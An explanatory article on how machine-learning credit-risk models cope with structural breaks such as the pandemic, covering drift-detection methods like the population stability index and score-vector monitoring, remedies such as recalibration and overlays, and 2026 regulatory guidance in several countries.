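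The benchmark was weak, too. Chinese rating agencies are slow to change their ratings, so a model that relies on them has little chance of following a crisis. All nine major agencies kept the property company Vanke at AAA throughout 2023, even as its spreads soared. At least one of the error figures for the pandemic must be wrong, because the reported root mean squared error for XGBoost, another tree-based method, is smaller than its mean absolute error, which is mathematically impossible. The forest's figures don't have this problem.

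### Smaller gains and outright failures

ML's lead depends on plenty of data. When Huang and colleagues gave their models only a borrower's assets and past record with MYbank, the random forest scored 0.67 and the scorecard 0.70. With only basic facts about the shop and its owner, the forest scored 0.54 and the scorecard 0.58. At the other lender, the ML score's advantage shrank for people who had been with their bank a long time. An established bank lending to its own customers may therefore gain less from ML than an online lender lending to new customers.

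A better-designed regression may also match machine learning. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) tested a model that treats a borrower's past balances and credit use as curves over time. On loans from a later period than the training data, the model beat a standard logistic regression, but only by 0.0078 on an AUC of 0.882. It did at least as well as XGBoost. All three models ranked borrowers somewhat less accurately in the later period, so some decline is normal even without a crisis.

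Many published comparisons would miss that decline. *PDx* (2025), a paper on digital lending, points out that researchers often test a credit model on cases from the same period as the training data.

*Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19* (2021) describes a clear failure of ML outside finance. An international airline used ML models to price extras. One of them predicted whether a customer would buy, and its performance dropped from 75% in training to 50% in testing, even though its developers had checked it thoroughly on past data. One of its inputs was the number of days between booking and departure, and the pandemic changed how far ahead people booked. The IMF paper warns about this kind of collapse. But the airline was not running an older model for comparison, and one that used the same input might have done just as badly.

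### Whether similar models could spread a shock

These comparisons each cover one model at a time, but Boukherouaa and colleagues also worry about many models being wrong together. They write, without offering data, that in a tail event (a rare and extreme event such as a financial crisis), inaccurate assessments by ML algorithms could quickly spread the shock through the financial system and undermine the policy response.

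The argument is that if a few specialist firms provide most of the algorithms, banks will end up with similar models trained on similar data. When a structural break comes, those models will tend to be wrong about the same borrowers at the same time, so the banks will refuse the same loans or sell the same assets. Some borrowers who would have survived will then default because nobody will refinance them, and their defaults will make the models appear to have been right. A central bank may cut interest rates to encourage lending, but that won't help borrowers whom every bank's model rates as too risky.

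A hypothetical example shows why similarity between models matters. Suppose ten banks each have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound borrower. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same borrower is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they all use the same model, the chance is 10%. Sound borrowers get one wrongful rejection on average either way, but with a shared model, one in ten cannot get a loan from any of the banks.

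There is evidence for some of the steps. Lenders already share screening on a large scale. Huang and colleagues report that by the end of 2019, Chinese banks and technology firms had jointly issued business loans worth 2 trillion yuan, about 2% of China's GDP, with the technology firms doing the initial screening and the banks providing most of the money. The shock of 2017 shows that lenders can cause defaults by pulling back at the same time. The online lender that Gambacorta and colleagues studied also pulled back, raising the score it required of applicants. But the lenders were all responding to a new regulation, and nothing suggests that they pulled back because their models were alike.

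American credit scores in 2020 are a counterexample. They were about as close to a shared model as finance had, yet lenders did not take the rise in scores at face value. A fully automated lender might not have made that correction, so how much discretion people keep probably affects the danger as much as how similar the models are.

None of this demonstrates every step of the argument. *Risks of an intelligent financial system*, from OMFIF, a think tank that follows central banks, describes the risks in the interaction between AI and the financial system as critical but "underexamined".

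Central banks may also be able to use ML to anticipate a crisis. Aldasoro and colleagues, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, built daily indicators of strain in three US markets: government bonds, foreign exchange and short-term lending. They used random forests to forecast the full range of likely conditions, including the worst, up to a year ahead. Gaston Gelos and Andreas Schrimpf of the BIS summarise the results in an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026). The forests' error in forecasting the worst tenth of foreign exchange outcomes three months ahead was up to 27% lower than that of a traditional model that extrapolates from past values. Investors' shifts into riskier funds during calm periods were among the most useful warning signs.

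The 27% is the most favourable figure they quote, and Schrimpf co-wrote the study. Still, in that study ML beat an older method at predicting the extremes, where a shortage of past examples should make learning hardest.

The same article describes a second model, a neural network that forecasts disruption in currency trading 60 working days ahead. Its developers, including Gelos, trained it on data up to the end of 2020, and it flagged higher risk before the banking turmoil of March 2023. It did not predict the disruption at the start of the pandemic. Gelos and Schrimpf explain that the cause was entirely outside the financial system, so there was no build-up in the markets for the model to detect.

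## What validation and monitoring can catch

In a box on credit underwriting, Boukherouaa and colleagues advise lenders and supervisors to "build robust validation and monitoring processes". Validation means checking a model before use and at intervals afterwards, and monitoring means tracking its inputs, outputs and errors while it is in use. In their section on robustness, they write that creating an AI system is very similar to developing software, so it needs quality control throughout development, testing and deployment. They recommend constant monitoring and separation of duties, which usually means that the people who build a model do not also approve it. They also call for new governance frameworks to strengthen supervision.

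The paper gives no metrics, thresholds or procedure. The comparison with software works well for bugs and sabotage but less well for structural breaks. Ordinary software that passed its tests last year will usually pass them again if it hasn't been changed, but a credit model can become wrong without any change to its code, so most of these errors have to be caught by monitoring.

That fits the Bank of England's call for checks that are more continuous than static tests. How much such monitoring can achieve depends on what a lender can observe and how soon.

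### Checking the inputs

A lender sees its applicants' data on the day they apply. The usual way to check those data for drift is the population stability index (PSI), which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe as something of an industry standard. The lender sorts borrowers into bands by credit score, then compares the share in each band now with the share when it built the model:

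PSI = sum over bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share).

Each term is zero or positive, because its two factors always have the same sign.

Suppose each of five bands held 20% of borrowers when the lender built the model. The bands now hold 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, from the lowest scores to the highest. The five PSI terms are 0.069, 0.014, 0, 0.011 and 0.041, which add up to about 0.135. Under a common rule of thumb that du Pisanie and colleagues quote, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. So this counts as a small change, even though the lowest band's share has halved.

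Du Pisanie and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds are hard to justify statistically. The alternative is a significance test, but banks have so many borrowers that even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

The PSI measures data drift. It contains no information about who defaulted, so it can miss concept drift completely. Applying it to the earlier examples, in which a lender's model gives one score to borrowers with clean records and another to those with missed payments, shows how badly it can mislead:

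| What changes | PSI | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The share with missed payments rises from 10% to 30% | 0.27 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Layoffs make clean-record borrowers riskier | 0 | 3.8% | 9.2% |
| Relief hides half of the missed payments, but not the risk | 0.04 | 2.9% | 3.8% |

The index is above the threshold for a substantial change when the model is exactly right, and it is zero when the model is most wrong. (The third row describes the period after relief ends.)

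A high PSI also doesn't show what has changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a new lender that checks everyone's credit file for marketing purposes. Each check adds an enquiry to the file, so a scorecard that links recent enquiries to higher risk gives everyone a worse score, although nobody has become riskier. Opposing changes in two inputs may also cancel out and leave the average prediction the same, so a lender needs to track each input separately.

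### Waiting for defaults

Only outcomes can confirm that a prediction was wrong, and loans take time to go bad. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a business takes on 100 customers with an average default probability of 5% over the next 12 months. It should expect five defaults, but it can't fully compare that number with actual defaults until the year is over. Even then, nine defaults would be weak evidence against the model, since chance alone would produce nine or more about 6% of the time. A lender with more customers gets clearer evidence, and counting early missed payments can provide partial evidence sooner.

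More frequent monitoring helps most in detecting changes in the inputs, because a lender can't check its predictions until the outcomes are known.

Payment relief makes this worse because it can hide the outcomes as well as the inputs. In the earlier relief example, the model would look almost perfect in a monitoring report written while relief lasted.

### A test on the 2007–2008 crisis

Better monitoring statistics can reveal drift sooner. In *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*, Zhang, Bui and Apley (2022) tested a method on data from 196,587 credit card customers of a large financial company. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on data from 2003 to 2005 to predict whether a customer would default within nine months of opening an account. They used data from 2006 to estimate how much the monitoring statistic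 normally varied, then applied it to data from January 2007 to August 2008.

Their method does not count the model's mistakes. It tracks how each new case would push the model's weights if the model could learn from it. For logistic regression, the push from one customer is

(*y* − *p*) × *x*,

where *y* is 1 if the customer defaulted and 0 otherwise, *p* is the predicted probability and *x* is the list of inputs. While the old relationship holds, these pushes average out to roughly zero for every input. If default among borrowers with clean records rises from 2% to 8%, the average of *y* − *p* in that group rises from 0 to 0.06, and the pushes stop cancelling.

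Zhang and colleagues keep a running average in which each new customer counts for 0.1%, so it mostly reflects the last thousand customers, or about a week. They combine the averages for all the model's weights into one measure of distance from normal and raise an alarm when that distance crosses a limit set from the 2006 data.

For the logistic regression, the alarm sounded consistently from about March 2007, nine months before the date the study uses for the start of the stock market crash. A monitor that tracked the model's error rate sounded consistently only from about January 2008. The results for the neural network were very similar. Error rates can react slowly because if one group becomes riskier and another safer, the mistakes may cancel and the total may hardly change.

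The method also gave some idea of what had gone wrong. The model's baseline default rate was too low, meaning that applicants with the same characteristics had become more likely to default. The model also put too much weight on a credit score from one of the company's older models.

This is good evidence that a lender can detect concept drift earlier than error rates would reveal it, but "nine months early" overstates the warning. The method needs known outcomes, so customers who defaulted entered the data on the day of default, while those who did not entered nine months after opening their accounts. The reliable customers in the March 2007 data had therefore opened their accounts in about June 2006, and the company could have been scoring applicants with an outdated model for much of the time since. Zhang and colleagues note that the subprime mortgage crisis had been developing gradually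 before the crash, so their method probably detected damage that had already begun rather than predicting it.

It is also a single test, by researchers who knew when the crisis had begun. That crisis developed much more slowly than a pandemic does. The basic method requires a model whose predictions vary smoothly with its weights. This excludes random forests and other tree-based models, although Zhang and colleagues discuss how the method might be extended to them.

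### Whether the borrowers or the records have changed

After an alarm, the lender still has to work out what kind of change triggered it. The 2026 paper *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* offers a set of tests for this. The researchers trained three kinds of model on 134,804 loans made in 2013 through LendingClub, a US online lender, and applied them to loans from 2016. They fixed their thresholds before interpreting the results, which made it harder to fit an explanation to the data afterwards.

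The default rate in the data rose from 15.6% to 23.3%. The models ranked borrowers as well as before, though not very well in either year (the AUC was between 0.61 and 0.66), but their predicted default probabilities were too low. Across ten groups of borrowers, predicted and actual default rates differed by an average of 7 to 8 percentage points. Raising all the predictions with a single adjustment cut the average difference to between 0.5 and 2.9 points.

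The researchers then trained new models on 2016 loans to see how much retraining would help. On the same test loans, the new models' AUC was on average only 0.013 higher than the old models'. As far as these tests could show, the default rate had shifted, but the relationship between borrowers' characteristics and their relative risk had mostly held. A lender in this position should probably try recalibrating its model before replacing it.

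The researchers checked how much drift the tests could have missed by changing 1.5%, 4.6% or 9.2% of the 2016 outcomes according to a rule based on debt and credit score. Only the largest change produced a clear response, and only with random forests. If this audit found no drift, that would therefore rule out at most a large change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes.

The audit can't determine whether borrowers became riskier, because the public data include only loans that had already ended in repayment or default. A 2016 loan that quickly defaulted would be included, but a healthy one that was still running would be missing, which could have inflated the later default rate. The researchers also kept the definition of default fixed, so they did not test what happens when a lender or a government changes how it records outcomes. Such a change could produce the same pattern as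 a real rise or fall in defaults. Telling them apart requires knowing how the records were made, which people could learn in 2020 by reading the CARES Act.

### What a lender can do about an alarm

Retraining, the obvious response, depends on outcomes that arrive late. Suppose the earlier lender, which retrains every month on five years of data, has to wait 12 months for each loan's outcome. A year after a structural break, almost none of its training data will be loans made after the break, although loans made shortly before it will show some of the damage. After two years, post-break loans will still cover only about 12 of the 60 months.

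The lender can drop old data faster, but Qian, Wang and colleagues (2021) note in *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* that a model that discards old data more abruptly reacts faster but is more likely to learn noise. They propose keeping all the data and training a second model to distinguish old loans from recent ones. The lender then checks the credit model on the old loans that most resemble recent ones. This method doesn't need outcomes for the recent loans, but without them it can't help when borrowers look the same as before and behave differently.

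A stress test runs the model on an invented or historical crisis before a real one happens. It can show that a model's predictions barely change when unemployment doubles. It requires mainly expert time, and its results are only as good as the scenario. Before 2020, few people would have written a scenario in which mass job losses came with fewer late payments. A test that changes only the inputs also assumes that the relationships the model learned still hold, so a lender preparing for concept drift has to invent new outcomes too, much as the audit researchers did.

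A lender can also keep a simpler model as a backup. Mondaq's *Model Risk Governance for Financial Institutions*, a legal summary of Canadian guidance, mentions keeping a retired model as a benchmark or fallback. The main advantage is that the lender can see at once when the two models' predictions start to diverge. But the lender must maintain both models, and it will usually lose accuracy if it switches to the backup. In the Chinese credit shock of 2017, the older methods did worse than machine learning, so falling back on a scorecard would have been a mistake. The two models may also make the same wrong predictions if they were trained on data from the same calm years.

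People can use information that is not in any dataset, such as the news that a government has suspended loan payments. They can overrule the model case by case or apply an overlay, a manual adjustment to its output, such as adding two percentage points to every predicted default rate. An overlay takes effect immediately and needs no new data, but somebody has to guess its size, and adding the same amount to every prediction does not correct errors in how the model ranks borrowers. Case-by-case decisions are slow and expensive, and they may bring back human prejudice, which Boukherouaa and colleagues hope algorithms can reduce.

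After a sudden shock, the most realistic approach seems to be for the lender to adjust the model's outputs using judgement, then retrain the model once outcomes arrive. The lender can use monitoring to decide when to start adjusting and to check whether the adjustment was roughly right.

### What regulators expect in late 2026

Boukherouaa and colleagues reported in 2021 that regulators disagreed about how to oversee AI in finance. The Monetary Authority of Singapore and the Dutch central bank had taken a broader approach and published principles for its use. Others, which the paper doesn't name, had concluded that existing regulations and expectations of good governance were sufficient.

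Singapore has gone further in the same direction. Its central bank issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of new regulation. The oversight requirements take effect in October 2027, and those on controls over a system's life cycle, which would normally include monitoring, in October 2028.

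The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems that score individuals' credit as high-risk. High-risk systems must stay accurate and robust throughout their life, and providers must keep collecting data on how these systems perform in use.

The UK, Canada and the US instead include ML in general rules for models. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) has applied since May 2024 to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The Authority, part of the Bank of England, expects independent validation of all types of model, whatever the technology.

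Some models recalibrate themselves as new data arrive, and a series of small updates can add up to a large change that no single check would catch. According to KPMG's *PRA model risk management principles* (2023), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects banks to assess the sum of these updates over a long enough period to tell whether they need to intervene. In *PS6/23*, the policy statement that accompanied the rules, the PRA accepts manual adjustments as an important tool.

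Canada will take a similar approach when *Guideline E-23*, from its financial regulator, OSFI, takes effect on 1 May 2027. Each institution will have to give its models risk ratings, which determine how often it reviews and monitors them. It should reassess a model's rating if the model's performance falls or its data changes materially. In a letter about the guideline, OSFI says institutions should set their own criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed.

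US regulators have recently loosened their approach. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other banking agencies, replaced SR 11-7, the joint guidance banks had followed since 2011. The agencies also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

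The new guidance describes monitoring as checking whether a model still performs as expected when clients, market conditions or the relevance of its data change. If the model doesn't, the bank may need an overlay, an adjustment or a new model. Banks should also compare predictions with real outcomes, including for models they buy, even though a vendor may not share the code or data behind them.

The guidance from the Federal Reserve and the other agencies sets no metric, threshold or fixed interval for revalidation. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for not complying with it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. They expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, which Singapore's guidelines cover.

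Banks should normally validate a model before they first use it, but the agencies accept that an urgent business need may require a bank to use a model first and validate it later. Until then, they suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. This exception is especially relevant to a structural break, because a bank has the most reason to replace a failing model quickly in a crisis, when most of the outcomes needed to check the replacement don't exist yet.
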